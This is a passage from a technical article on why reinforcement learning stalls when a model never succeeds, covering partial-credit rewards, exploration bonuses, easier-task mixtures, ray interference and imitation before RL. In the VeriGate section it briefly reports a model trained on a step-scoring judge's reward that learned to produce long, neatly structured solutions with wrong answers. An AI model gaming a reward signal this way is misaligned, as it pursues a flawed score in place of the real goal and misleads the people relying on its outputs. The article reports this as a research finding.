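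The example depends on partial credit. With a binary reward and a single task, the expected reward equals the success probability p, so a small exact gradient step can't raise the expected reward while lowering p. But a real training set contains many tasks, and training raises their average success probability, so p can fall on an individual task while the average rises.

### Changing the starting probability by hand

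Clay and colleagues tested the role of coverage by changing it directly. For the film line, they made two altered versions of each of four models. The first, SFT+, had supervised fine-tuning on data in which 20% of the examples were the target line and the rest were other film quotes, included to keep the model from forgetting everything else. They trained the second, SFT−, to maximise the loss on the line until the model almost never produced it. They then ran reinforcement learning with the sparse reward on the original and both altered versions. The table gives the share of 10,000 samples that contained the line before and after this training.

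| Model | SFT+ | Base | SFT− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

All the versions that started at 3.5% or above ended above 92%, and all those that started at 0.00% never improved. Size didn't make up for missing coverage. The unmodified largest model never produced the line, and it learned nothing from training until imitation raised its coverage.

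The unmodified Qwen2-7B, which started at a 3.5% success rate, made no visible progress for about 40 training steps and then quickly learned the line. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.48% and mostly failed. The paper's text describes this run as a complete failure, but its table lists the model at 10.0% afterwards. With eight attempts per update, these starting rates would give at least one success in about a quarter of the updates for the larger model and about 4% for the smaller one. That might be enough to explain the contrast, since in a run of fixed length the smaller model would have far fewer successes to learn from.

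The second experiment used the AIME problem and one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Here the SFT+ version learned from a correct derivation. Each figure is the share of 128 attempts that reached the right answer.

| | SFT+ | Base | SFT− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.92% | 0.00% |
| After training with sparse reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0.00% |
| After training with dense reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0.00% |

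With the sparse reward, the unmodified model went from five successes in 128 to thirteen, only just more than chance would explain. Its starting probability was slightly higher than the 3.5% that was enough for the film line, so the threshold is not the same for every task. One possible reason is that all successes on the film line contain the same words and reinforce the same behaviour. An answer of 117 can come from many different derivations, including faulty ones, and reinforcing one may not help much with the others.

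### What partial credit changed

The dense reward raised the same model from 3.9% to 92.2%. Clay and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution for the five milestones: setting up a valid approach such as factoring, finding the right relations between x and y, handling the limits of −100 and 100, counting the solutions of one branch, and subtracting the overlap at (0, 0). The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, respectively. The credit rises because a model given equal credit for each step might stop after the first few.

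A final answer of 117 earned a reward of 1, regardless of which milestones the attempt had reached, and an answer of 118, which was off by one, earned 0.6. Repeating the same reasoning without progress reduced the reward by 0.3, and failing to give a final answer in the required format reduced it by 0.5.

With such a reward, the model can start learning before it gets all five milestones right in a single attempt. If one attempt finds the factors and another doesn't, the first gets a higher score even if both end in a wrong answer. The model can then raise its chance of reaching each milestone one at a time. Clay and colleagues found that the trained model combined partial steps into solutions that differed from the derivation used for SFT+.

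They conclude that the limit imposed by the base model comes from sparse rewards and isn't inherent in reinforcement learning. The experiment supports this only in part. At p = 3.9%, a correct answer was rare, but repeated sampling could easily find one. The film line was a harder test. A reward based on edit distance raised Qwen3-1.7B from 0.48% to 48.8%, but Qwen2-1.5B only from 0.31% to 7.0%. Neither dense reward worked on a version that started at 0.00%.

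The SFT− version's average dense reward on the AIME problem rose to about 0.6, although it never gave the right answer. Under the scoring rules, a solution scores 0.6 if it reaches all five milestones but ends in a wrong number, and an answer of 118 also scores 0.6. So the model may have relearned nearly everything except the final answer that its earlier training had suppressed.

All these runs had a single target, used for both training and testing. This makes p easy to measure, but it excludes a source of first successes in ordinary training, where practice on easier problems can raise p on harder ones. SFT− is also unusual because the experimenters had pushed the model away from the answer, which could be harder to overcome than never having learned it.

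### Does reinforcement learning only reweight?

The best-known argument that the base model sets the limit comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards (automatic pass-or-fail checks) by measuring pass@k for large k. The trained models did better with a few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts, k, grew.

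*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains how to tell whether training has extended the range of problems a model can solve. It has if the trained model solves problems that the base model failed at large k, given the same number of attempts. If pass@1 improves but pass@k at large k stays the same or falls, training has mainly moved probability among solutions the base model could already produce.

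Experiments with random rewards support reweighting. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by giving each answer a random reward between 0 and 1. Training on 100 maths problems this way raised the model's accuracy on two maths benchmarks, which replicates an earlier finding by another group. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. When the training set was 10,000 prompts from general conversations, accuracy barely improved on one benchmark and fell on the other.

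The same treatment harmed a different model, a version of OLMo 3, which fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after 400 steps on 100 maths problems with random rewards. Clay and colleagues argue that common answers receive more random rewards because the model gives them more often, so training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. This explanation is incomplete, because the average of ∇ log π is zero, so a reward unrelated to the answer gives an expected update of zero. The effect must come from sampling noise or from details such as clipping.

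Training can also narrow the range of problems a model can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports a controlled study with 3,000 prompts in which a model trained with ordinary GRPO could no longer solve some problems that the base model could. The losses were concentrated on problems the base model solved only rarely. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts, for example, 256 attempts contain a success 92% of the time, but a training group of eight does so only 7.7% of the time. Updates driven by other problems can then eliminate the rare solutions before the model has learned from them. The study preserved these solutions by keeping the model close to its original behaviour on such problems and training freely only where the base model succeeds often enough.

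The best recent result on the other side is in *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal program specifications that a computer can test by running them. It compares the supervised fine-tuned model before and after reinforcement learning, using up to 256 attempts on each of about 300 problems.

| Problems solved within 256 attempts | Number |
|---|---|
| By both models | 256 |
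| Only after reinforcement learning | 33 |
| Only before it | 1 |
| By neither | 10 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 85.7% of problems with 256 attempts at each. Afterwards, it solved 88.2% with eight attempts and 96.3% with 256. *AuXSpec* also cites Liu and colleagues (2025), who reported that long reinforcement learning runs help most where the starting model is weak.

This is good evidence that the range of problems solvable with 256 attempts has grown, but it doesn't show that training started from nothing. A problem with p = 0.5% produces 256 failures in a row about 28% of the time, so the earlier model could probably already solve some of the 33 on rare attempts. The gap between the two models also narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 points as k went from 128 to 256, partly because the better model had fewer unsolved problems left. Training also started from a model that had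 already learned from demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show what a raw base model could have done.

The two positions are closer than they sound. In the 50-step derivation, a model that is right 70% of the time at each step has a one in 55 million chance of success. If practice on other problems raises its accuracy at each step to 90%, the chance rises to about one in 190, and 256 attempts will find a correct derivation 73% of the time. Training has only shifted probability at each step towards something the model was already likely to do, but the model can now learn from a problem it had almost no chance of solving before.

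This route works only if the model sometimes solves other problems that train the same steps. If every attempt at a problem fails and nothing carries over from other problems, both camps expect the model to learn nothing from a binary reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that the model first needs some structure from outside, and Clay and colleagues got their large improvement by building that structure into the reward.

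## Exploration bonuses, denser rewards and easier tasks

An engineer can also help the policy without a demonstration, by rewarding it for trying new things, scoring its intermediate steps, or adding easier tasks to the training set. Sometimes this is enough for the policy to learn the task.

### Novelty bonuses

A novelty bonus is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. A common choice adds 1/√n(s) to the task reward, where n(s) is the number of times the policy has reached situation s. The first visit to a situation earns a bonus of 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1, so training favors unfamiliar situations even if the task reward is always zero.

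Exact counts don't work well on game screens, because most screens are new in some detail. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) instead measures novelty with two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to predict the first one's output on the screens seen so far. The prediction error is small on familiar kinds of screens and large on new ones, so it can serve as the bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, PPO averaged 2,497 points without this bonus and 8,152 with it, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. A policy trained only on the bonus, without the game's score, still found more than half of the rooms.

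On Pitfall!, another game with very sparse rewards, PPO never found a positive reward with or without the bonus. Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus handles short-term choices but not long-term plans. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer doors for an immediate reward, and the policy rarely did this.

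Counting visits to a situation is even harder with text, because the situation is everything written so far, which almost never repeats in long answers. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried counting similar answers instead, by converting each answer into a vector and sorting the vectors into cells. Most answers landed in the same few cells or their neighbours, so the counts were little help in identifying new reasoning. Methods that avoid cells invert a large matrix, which takes a lot of computation for vectors of this size.

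Dai and colleagues therefore based their bonus on surprise, measured as the average of −log π over an answer's tokens. To keep the model from preferring odd answers to correct ones, they capped the bonus at a fraction of the absolute task reward. This gained about 3 points on AIME problems. But if a failure scores 0, the cap is also 0, and a group of failures again carries no signal. (Scoring failures −1 would avoid this.)

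*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) got better results by measuring novelty in the model's internal activations. An answer earns a larger bonus if its activations differ from those of the other answers in its group. After training with this bonus, a 7-billion-parameter model solved as many AIME 2024 problems with 80 attempts per problem as its GRPO-trained counterpart did with 256. The bonus doesn't depend on the task reward, so the model still receives it when every attempt fails. In that case it moves the policy towards its most unusual failures, and most unusual answers are wrong. The benchmarks contained problems that the starting model could already solve, so the results don't show whether this eventually produces a first success.

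### More randomness and pass@k objectives

Most language models explore in a simpler way. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), variety comes mainly from sampling tokens at random. Engineers adjust this with an entropy bonus or the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. *Count Counts* (2025) argues that this varies individual tokens but doesn't produce a coherent change of approach over a whole solution.

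Extra randomness can also make success less likely. In the 50-step derivation, a model that is right 90% of the time at each step succeeds about once in 190 attempts. If extra randomness lowers this to 80%, it succeeds about once in 70,000. Randomness helps if the model fails because it makes a few crucial choices far too rarely, but an entropy bonus affects all the other choices too.

Qu and colleagues tested an entropy bonus combined with a KL penalty on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row. They counted a problem as solvable if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. The combination did not make more problems solvable. It also caused the entropy of the model's next-token choices to rise sharply early in training, and the model never recovered.

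They then dropped the bonus and raised PPO's upper clipping limit. With the usual limit of 0.2, a batch gives no incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.001 beyond 0.0012. A rare success therefore has little effect on the tokens that made it rare, so DAPO uses a higher upper limit. In this experiment, however, the higher limit also increased entropy and made no more problems solvable than the entropy bonus had.

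Qu and colleagues explain that one or a few gradient steps can't make a whole unlikely solution likely. The update takes probability away from the model's usual tokens without establishing the new ones. Some of the largest probability increases go to words like "Wait" and "maybe", which many continuations can follow, so the rest of the text also becomes more random. The clipping limit makes no difference in a group with no successes.

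A third option is to train for pass@k, which encourages the model to vary its attempts. Differentiating the formula for pass@k gives

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p

For small p, this is about k times the ordinary gradient. But ∇p contains a factor p, so the pass@k gradient also shrinks with p and is zero at p = 0.

The same thing happens in a finite group. In Qu and colleagues' version, each success among n attempts has a weight of k/n. A failure's weight is k/n multiplied by the probability that k − 1 of the other attempts, picked at random, include a success. If no attempt succeeds, all the weights are zero. If one of eight attempts succeeds and k is 4, the success gets 0.5 and each failure gets 0.21. If k is 8, all eight attempts get a weight of 1, and subtracting the group average removes the signal. In the experiments, both the share of solvable problems and the average reward fell steadily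 as k increased.

### Four algorithms on a star graph

The big star puzzle is a cleaner test because the model had no successes to start from. Prakash and Buvanesh gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct each network as a list of connected pairs. In a small example, the pairs are 81–252, 97–124, 285–182, 97–285, 97–81 and 124–199, and the path from 97 to 252 is 97, 81, 252. This is a Degree-3-Path-3 (3×3) graph, which has three branches and three nodes on each path, including the centre. The hard task is 10×10. The model made five attempts per graph, with up to 4,096 tokens each.

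The simplest of the four algorithms was Dr. GRPO, which is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. When all five attempts fail, each one gets an advantage of zero.

VinePPO is meant to give credit to individual steps. It cuts an attempt into steps and has the policy write three continuations from each of the points before and after a step. The step's advantage is the change in the continuations' success rate. These success rates are computed from the same final rewards, so if every continuation fails, the advantage is zero. Even if getting the first half of a path right raises the true chance of success from 0.01% to 1%, three continuations from there will all fail 97% of the time. On the 10×10 graph, Prakash and Buvanesh never saw a continuation succeed.

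Rewarding Progress works similarly, except that a different policy, called the prover, writes the continuations. The default prover is the starting model given four tries, with the best one counted, and it never succeeded either. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried two much stronger provers. One, trained only on 5×5 graphs, solved about 65% of 10×10 graphs, and the other, trained on both sizes, solved about 85%. Early in training, these provers made about 50% and 60% of the step advantages nonzero, respectively, but the model still never learned the task. Its answers often degenerated into repeated characters.

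Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained. The provers may also have been too strong. A prover that solves 65% of graphs would solve over 98% with four independent tries, so it might often succeed even after a bad step. That would make good and bad steps hard to tell apart. A dense signal alone was not enough here. The dense reward that worked for Clay and colleagues used milestones from a known solution, and their model already succeeded occasionally.

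The fourth algorithm, best-of-N-aware training, resembles the pass@k objective but weights failures differently. If f is the model's failure rate, each failure has a negative weight of size

N(1 − fᴺ⁻¹) / (1 − fᴺ)

With N = 8, this approaches 7 as f approaches 1, so the update sharply lowers the probability of whatever the model has just written. Prakash and Buvanesh limited the weights to 3, but with a weak KL penalty the answers still grew longer and collapsed into repeated characters. A stronger penalty early in training prevented the collapse, but the success rate stayed at zero.

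In an earlier blog post about these experiments, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) mention that supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of successful solutions helped on the graph task. They left it out of the comparison to see what was possible without it.

### Mixing in easier graphs

Prakash and Buvanesh succeeded without demonstrations by changing the training data. They mixed 10×10 graphs with easier ones in equal proportions and trained with plain Dr. GRPO.

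| Graphs added to the 10×10 set | What the model did | Learned 10×10? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never succeeded | No |
| 5×2 | Looked up the target in the list, with no backtracking | No |
| 2×5 | Often explored two branches and then answered | No |
| 5×5 | Learned a method that also works on larger graphs | Yes |
| 5×2, 2×5 and 5×5 | Learned all four sizes | Yes |

When the easy graphs were all 5×2 or all 2×5, the average reward levelled off at about 0.5, which is what a model gets for solving all the easy graphs and none of the hard ones. Both kinds have a shortcut. In a 5×2 graph, the target is directly connected to the centre, so the answer is the two nodes named in the question. In a 2×5 graph, checking two branches is always enough.

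A 5×5 graph has no such shortcut. The model has to follow a branch to its end without inventing connections, go back, and try the next one. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that once the model has learned these routines, it searches among them rather than among individual tokens, which makes it far more likely to find a correct path on the larger graph.

The first prover solved about 65% of 10×10 graphs without having trained on any. The 10×10 task gave no reward at the start, but it required little that the model couldn't learn on smaller graphs. At a 65% success rate, 88% of groups of five attempts contain both successes and failures. A curriculum, which orders tasks from easy to hard, would therefore probably work here too, with 5×5 graphs before 10×10 ones.

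Prakash and Buvanesh recommend adding every available easier task, because it is hard to know beforehand which will help. They tested this only on star graphs, with one model.

### Ray interference

Qu and colleagues also mixed hard problems with easy ones, which the model initially solved about 30% of the time. They found that the easy problems hindered learning on the hard ones.

| Training set | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt |
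|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.57% | 7.42% | 48.1% |
| Hard only | 13.55% | 32.89% | 49.6% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.22% | 23.81% | 57.2% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.24% | 25.12% | 61.9% |

Adding easy problems raised the score on AIME, which is closer to them in difficulty, but lowered the score on the hard set. In a separate run with even easier problems, which the model initially solved about 60% of the time, it learned to solve even fewer of the hard problems.

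Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, an effect named by Schaul, Borsa and colleagues in *Ray Interference* (2019). It can occur only if the tasks pull shared parameters in different directions and the speed of learning on each task depends on how well the policy already does on it. Policy gradient methods meet the second condition because the policy learns from its own successes.

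The simplest example has two tasks with the same two possible answers, A and B. A is right for the first task and B for the second. The policy has one parameter for each task and one shared parameter that favours A over B in both. If p₁ and p₂ are the success probabilities, following the exact gradient of p₁ + p₂ changes p₁ at the rate

2[p₁(1 − p₁)]² − p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)

The first term comes from learning the task itself. The second comes from the other task, which pushes the shared parameter the wrong way.

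Suppose the first task is hard, with p₁ = 0.01, and the second is easier, with p₂ = 0.3. The first term is then about 0.0002 and the second about 0.0021, so the policy gets worse at the hard task while it learns the easy one. This continues until p₂ is at least 0.98. By then p₁ is even smaller than at the start, so learning the hard task takes a long time. In simulations with eight tasks, each plateau typically lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

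Supervised learning on the correct answers avoids these plateaus. Its gradient for a task with success probability p has a factor of 1 − p, where the policy gradient has p(1 − p), so the task with the lowest success probability gets the most weight. The tasks' updates still interfere through the shared parameter, but progress on the hard task no longer has to wait until the easier ones are learned.

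### When easier tasks help

The same example shows how an easy task can help. If A were the right answer for both tasks, the second term would have a plus sign, and p₁ would rise about twelve times as fast as without the easy task. The easy task would also raise the log-odds of success on the hard task at the same rate however small p₁ was. Practice on easy tasks can therefore move a hard task out of the zero-success regime if both tasks need the same change in the model.

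This fits the star-graph results. The 5×5 and 10×10 graphs require the same method, while training on the 2×5 graphs rewards a habit that fails on larger ones. The hard set in Qu and colleagues' experiment has 256 competition problems, and a trick that solves one may not work on another.

Qu and colleagues tested the effect of relatedness directly by training a model on one hard problem and one easy one. They compared two easy problems that the model initially solved about equally often, one worded like the hard problem and one worded very differently. With the unrelated problem, the model learned the hard one much more slowly than when it trained on the hard one alone. The related problem was less harmful, but whether it helped is unclear, because the paper says in one place that it slightly sped up training and in another that it required many more steps. Similar wording is also a crude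 measure of relatedness. A 2×5 graph puzzle reads almost exactly like a 10×10 one, but practising on the smaller puzzle didn't help with the larger one.

The experiments also differ in how much the model learned without easy tasks. On the 10×10 graphs the model earned no reward, so easier graphs had no progress to disrupt. Qu and colleagues' model went from 0.57% to 13.55% by training on hard problems alone. Its rare successes were enough to learn from, and easy problems interfered with that learning. Easy problems may also have reduced the training time spent on hard ones. If all runs had the same number of steps, the hard problems received half of the attempts in the even mixture and about a fifth in the larger one. This can't explain why related and unrelated problems had different effects, though, since each took up the same share of attempts.

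Adding every available easier task is therefore a reasonable first step when the model earns no reward on the hard task and smaller versions of that task exist. Adding them can do harm when the hard problems are varied and the model occasionally solves them.

### Learning from groups that all fail

Some methods try to learn from a group of failures directly. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, proposed RL-ZVP, which behaves like GRPO when a group contains both outcomes. If every attempt fails, it gives each token the advantage

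−α(H_max − H)

where H is the entropy of the model's choice at that token, H_max is the highest such entropy in the answer, and α is a constant, usually 0.1. Tokens that the model chose with confidence get the largest penalty, while tokens at uncertain points, where the solution could have branched, get little or none. When every attempt succeeds, the advantage is +αH.

This signal consists of the verdict "wrong" and the model's own uncertainty, neither of which contains information about the right answer. The entropy at each point depends only on the text before it, not on the token the model picks next, so the earlier argument that ∇log π averages to zero applies at each point. If all attempts fail, most of the update therefore cancels on average. The rest comes from details such as H_max, which depends on the whole answer, and the sixteen gradient steps that Le and colleagues take on each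 batch.

RL-ZVP nevertheless beat GRPO in average accuracy across six maths benchmarks, by 2.8 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 5.2 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. Le and colleagues then trained the smaller model with parts of the method removed and measured its average accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.8% |
| RL-ZVP using only all-fail groups | 47.3% |
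| RL-ZVP using only all-correct groups | 47.8% |
| Full RL-ZVP | 49.9% |

Learning from failures alone added only half a point. The full method's gain also depended heavily on α. Accuracy fell back to 46.8% at α = 0.05 and 45.8% at α = 0.3. The larger model may have benefited more from failures, since it initially solved fewer than 5% of the problems in a batch, but Le and colleagues didn't run this comparison on that model.

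VeriGate, the method from Agrawal and colleagues, adds information from outside the policy by using a process reward model, a separate network trained to score individual steps of a solution. It uses this model only when every attempt in a group scores zero. Each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 get credits of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. VeriGate then converts the credits into advantages by subtracting the group's average credit and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

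The restriction to all-fail groups matters because the judge makes mistakes. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the judge's combined score for every problem, it learned to write long, neatly structured solutions with wrong answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 14.2%, compared with 39.8% for GRPO and 41.6% for VeriGate. The judge was also less reliable on harder problems, where it is most likely to be needed, and gave many correct solutions to them low scores.

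Agrawal and colleagues also trained the smaller model only on 2,969 MATH problems on which every attempt still failed after one pass of GRPO. The VeriGate version then solved 35% of MATH-500, compared with 20% for the GRPO version, so the model learned something useful from the step scores. But the share of correct answers on the training problems stayed close to zero with both methods.

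## Imitating demonstrations before reinforcement learning

That model learned something from step scores, but the scores couldn't supply the correct solutions it was missing. Demonstrations can supply those solutions, and training with them usually has two stages. The policy first imitates the demonstrations, then continues with reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

The first stage is behaviour cloning, which minimises the loss −log π(a | s), summed over every step of every demonstration. This works even if the policy has never succeeded at the task. The second stage starts PPO or GRPO from the cloned network and uses the ordinary pass-or-fail reward.

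Suppose a task takes ten steps, and the policy initially gets each step right half the time. Its success probability p is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If imitation raises the chance of getting each step right to 90%, p rises to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The table shows how this changes the share of groups that contain both successes and failures.

| Chance of getting each step right | p | Informative groups, G = 8 | Informative groups, G = 16 |
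|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 20.5% | 36.8% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 96.7% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 55.2% | 80.0% |

The cloned policy doesn't have to be good for reinforcement learning to take over. At 70% success per step, it still fails 97% of the time, but more than a third of groups of sixteen attempts now provide a learning signal. At 99% per step, there is less left to learn, and fewer groups are informative.

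*PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023) used this recipe to train a simulated robot to find an object, such as a plant or a bed, in a house it had never seen. The robot earned a reward only if it stopped within a metre of the object in 500 actions or fewer. PPO from scratch made no progress. A policy trained to imitate 20,000 human demonstrations succeeded in 52.0% of attempts, and PPO then raised this to 61.9%. Clay and colleagues used the same recipe for their SFT+ models.

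### Errors that compound

Imitation alone rarely produces a reliable policy for a long task, because even a small chance of error at each step adds up. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that a single mistake can lead to situations that no demonstration contains. If an agent trained this way lands slightly to the left of where the human player landed in Montezuma's Revenge, it has no example of what to do next, and its next action is more likely to be wrong.

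In the worst case, the clone makes an error with probability ε at each step and never recovers. An error at step t then spoils the remaining H − t steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is about εH²/2. With ε = 0.001, that is about 5 steps in a 100-step attempt and 20 in a 200-step attempt. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no imitation algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth on every task, even if it can ask the demonstrator for the right action in any situation it reaches. With a pass-or-fail score, an attempt can lose only one point however early it goes wrong, so the chance of failure grows at most like εH.

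*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) mentions one partial remedy, adding noise while recording the demonstrations so that they include recoveries. Reinforcement learning deals with the problem more directly because the policy practises in the situations its own mistakes lead to.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

A clone also inherits the demonstrator's limits. Its loss measures agreement with the demonstrator, so copying a bad move counts as much as copying a good one. AlphaGo, the Go program DeepMind introduced in 2016, therefore first learned to predict human moves and then improved by playing against itself.

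AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, used no human games. After three days of self-play it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and after 40 days it was stronger than every earlier version. This shows that demonstrations were unnecessary for playing Go at this level, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human games because AlphaGo Zero also had a different network and search procedure.

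An agent could learn Go without demonstrations because every game has a winner, so even a player that moves at random wins about half its games against a copy of itself and is never in the zero-success regime. The opponent improves along with the player, which keeps the win rate p near one half. A maths problem or a locked door in a video game doesn't adapt to the policy.

### Video PreTraining

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) applied the two-stage method to a task that random play has almost no chance of completing. The policy had to craft a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft within ten minutes, or 12,000 actions, using the same mouse and keyboard controls as a human player. Even collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, which a policy that attacks half the time would manage about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

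The web has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they don't show which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore paid people to play while a program recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. Inferring an action is easier than choosing one, because the later frames show its effect. The network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of web videos, and then trained a policy to imitate the players in those videos.

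In the second stage, the policy received a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe, so the reward was not binary. Thousands of actions could still separate one reward from the next. The table shows how far the policy got from three starting points.

| Starting point | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Random network | Occasional sticks, never reliable log collection |
| Clone of all the videos | Iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
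| The same clone with further training on early-game videos | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

The third policy also made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal made the iron pickaxe in 57%, found diamonds in 15%, and crafted the diamond pickaxe in 12%. Baker and colleagues suggest that the second policy stalled because it was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials. After imitation, there was still a point in the task beyond which the policy never succeeded, but it came later.

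### Forgetting skills before they pay off

The successful run also had a KL penalty for diverging from a frozen copy of the clone. Without it, progress stopped after about 100,000 of 1.3 million episodes, and the policy never got beyond the four simplest items, which the clone could already make. While the policy was learning to chop logs more reliably, few attempts reached the later steps. The updates still changed parameters that those steps depended on, and no data from the later steps corrected the changes.

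The penalty replaced the usual entropy bonus, so that a policy receiving no reward would act more like a human player instead of more randomly. Baker and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each iteration, so it fell to 0.027 over about 4,000 iterations. This schedule protected the cloned skills early in training and later let the policy depart from them.

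*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of forgetting in other games. The experiments in the dungeon game NetHack started from a clone of a rule-based bot. The clone scored just over 5,000 points and rarely left the first level. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered its score, which didn't recover. When a KL penalty was added to keep the policy close to the clone, the score rose above 10,000.

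For Montezuma's Revenge, Wołczyk and colleagues trained a policy on the rooms from Room 7 onwards and then had it play from the first room. The same penalty failed here because it applied to the situations the policy was currently visiting. In the early rooms, it therefore kept the policy close to the behaviour of a network that had not been trained on those rooms. They got better results by storing situations from the later rooms and penalizing changes in the policy's behaviour in them. The improvement appeared after about 20 million steps, when the policy began to reach Room 7.

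The same remedy worked for a simulated robot arm that had to do four jobs in a row. The starting policy could already do the last two, but this hardly helped ordinary reinforcement learning. With the stored situations, the robot completed all four jobs in 80% of attempts.

This problem is less of a risk when GRPO trains on a single task with a strict pass-or-fail reward, because every successful attempt contains all the necessary steps. When it trains on many tasks, updates from the easy ones can still erase skills that only the hard ones need.

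### An untrained critic

PPO also needs a critic, which imitation doesn't produce. A new critic's predictions are arbitrary, so the first updates can ruin the cloned policy. Ramrakhya and colleagues point out that a critic trained on the demonstrations would be far too optimistic, because the demonstrations are all successes.

The usual remedy is a critic warm-up, in which the critic trains alone on the cloned policy's attempts before the policy starts to change. Ramrakhya and colleagues tested this on their robot and also tried changing the learning rates gradually at the switch.

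| Training after imitation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 52.0% |
| PPO with a new critic | 53.6% |
| With critic warm-up | 56.7% |
| With critic warm-up and gradual change of both learning rates | 61.9% |

Baker and colleagues took the simpler precaution of setting the critic's output weights to zero, so that its first predictions were at least not random.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found a more severe failure in a 32-billion-parameter language model. They had started the critic as a copy of a reward model, which scores finished answers. Such a model gives low scores to unfinished text, so the critic's predictions tend to rise as an answer gets longer. PPO counts each rise as an advantage and passes part of it back to earlier tokens, giving them too much credit. According to Yuan and colleagues, this shortened the answers and destroyed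 the long reasoning that the model had learned by imitation.

Ordinary PPO ended with 5.6% on AIME problems. Training the critic first raised this to 29.4%. Yuan and colleagues then raised it to 41.9% by removing the reward decay from the critic's training target while keeping it for the policy. With the decay, the final reward shrank by 5% with each token further from the end, so only 0.6% of it was left at 100 tokens from the end. GRPO, which has no critic, scored 35.8%.

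The warm-up can also be too long. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the AIME score was 20.6% with 50 steps of warm-up, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic overfits, and *ReinFlow* (2025) warns of the same problem in robotics. More varied data may reduce overfitting. In *S3AC* (2026), training the critic on attempts by policies of different strengths, rather than only the starting policy's attempts, led to faster learning and a better final model.

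The warm-up does not always help. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that the critic's initialization hardly affected PPO, while SFT of the policy was indispensable. That work trained chat models on human preferences, where a bad critic probably does less damage because there is less long reasoning to disrupt. In *Policy Decorator* (2024), a warm-up made training unstable, but the cause was that the algorithm, SAC, lost control of the automatic adjustment of its entropy bonus.

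### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the cold start

For language models, pretraining is already a form of imitation, and it may be enough on its own. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO to a base model without any SFT, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If every training problem had started at p = 15.6%, about 93% of groups of sixteen would have been informative. The base model's pretraining data also included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it probably contained some demonstrations of this kind of reasoning.

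R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training the next model, R1, with SFT on a few thousand readable solutions, called "cold-start" data. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included some of R1-Zero's solutions, which people had filtered and corrected. The final R1 then went through another round of SFT and another of reinforcement learning.

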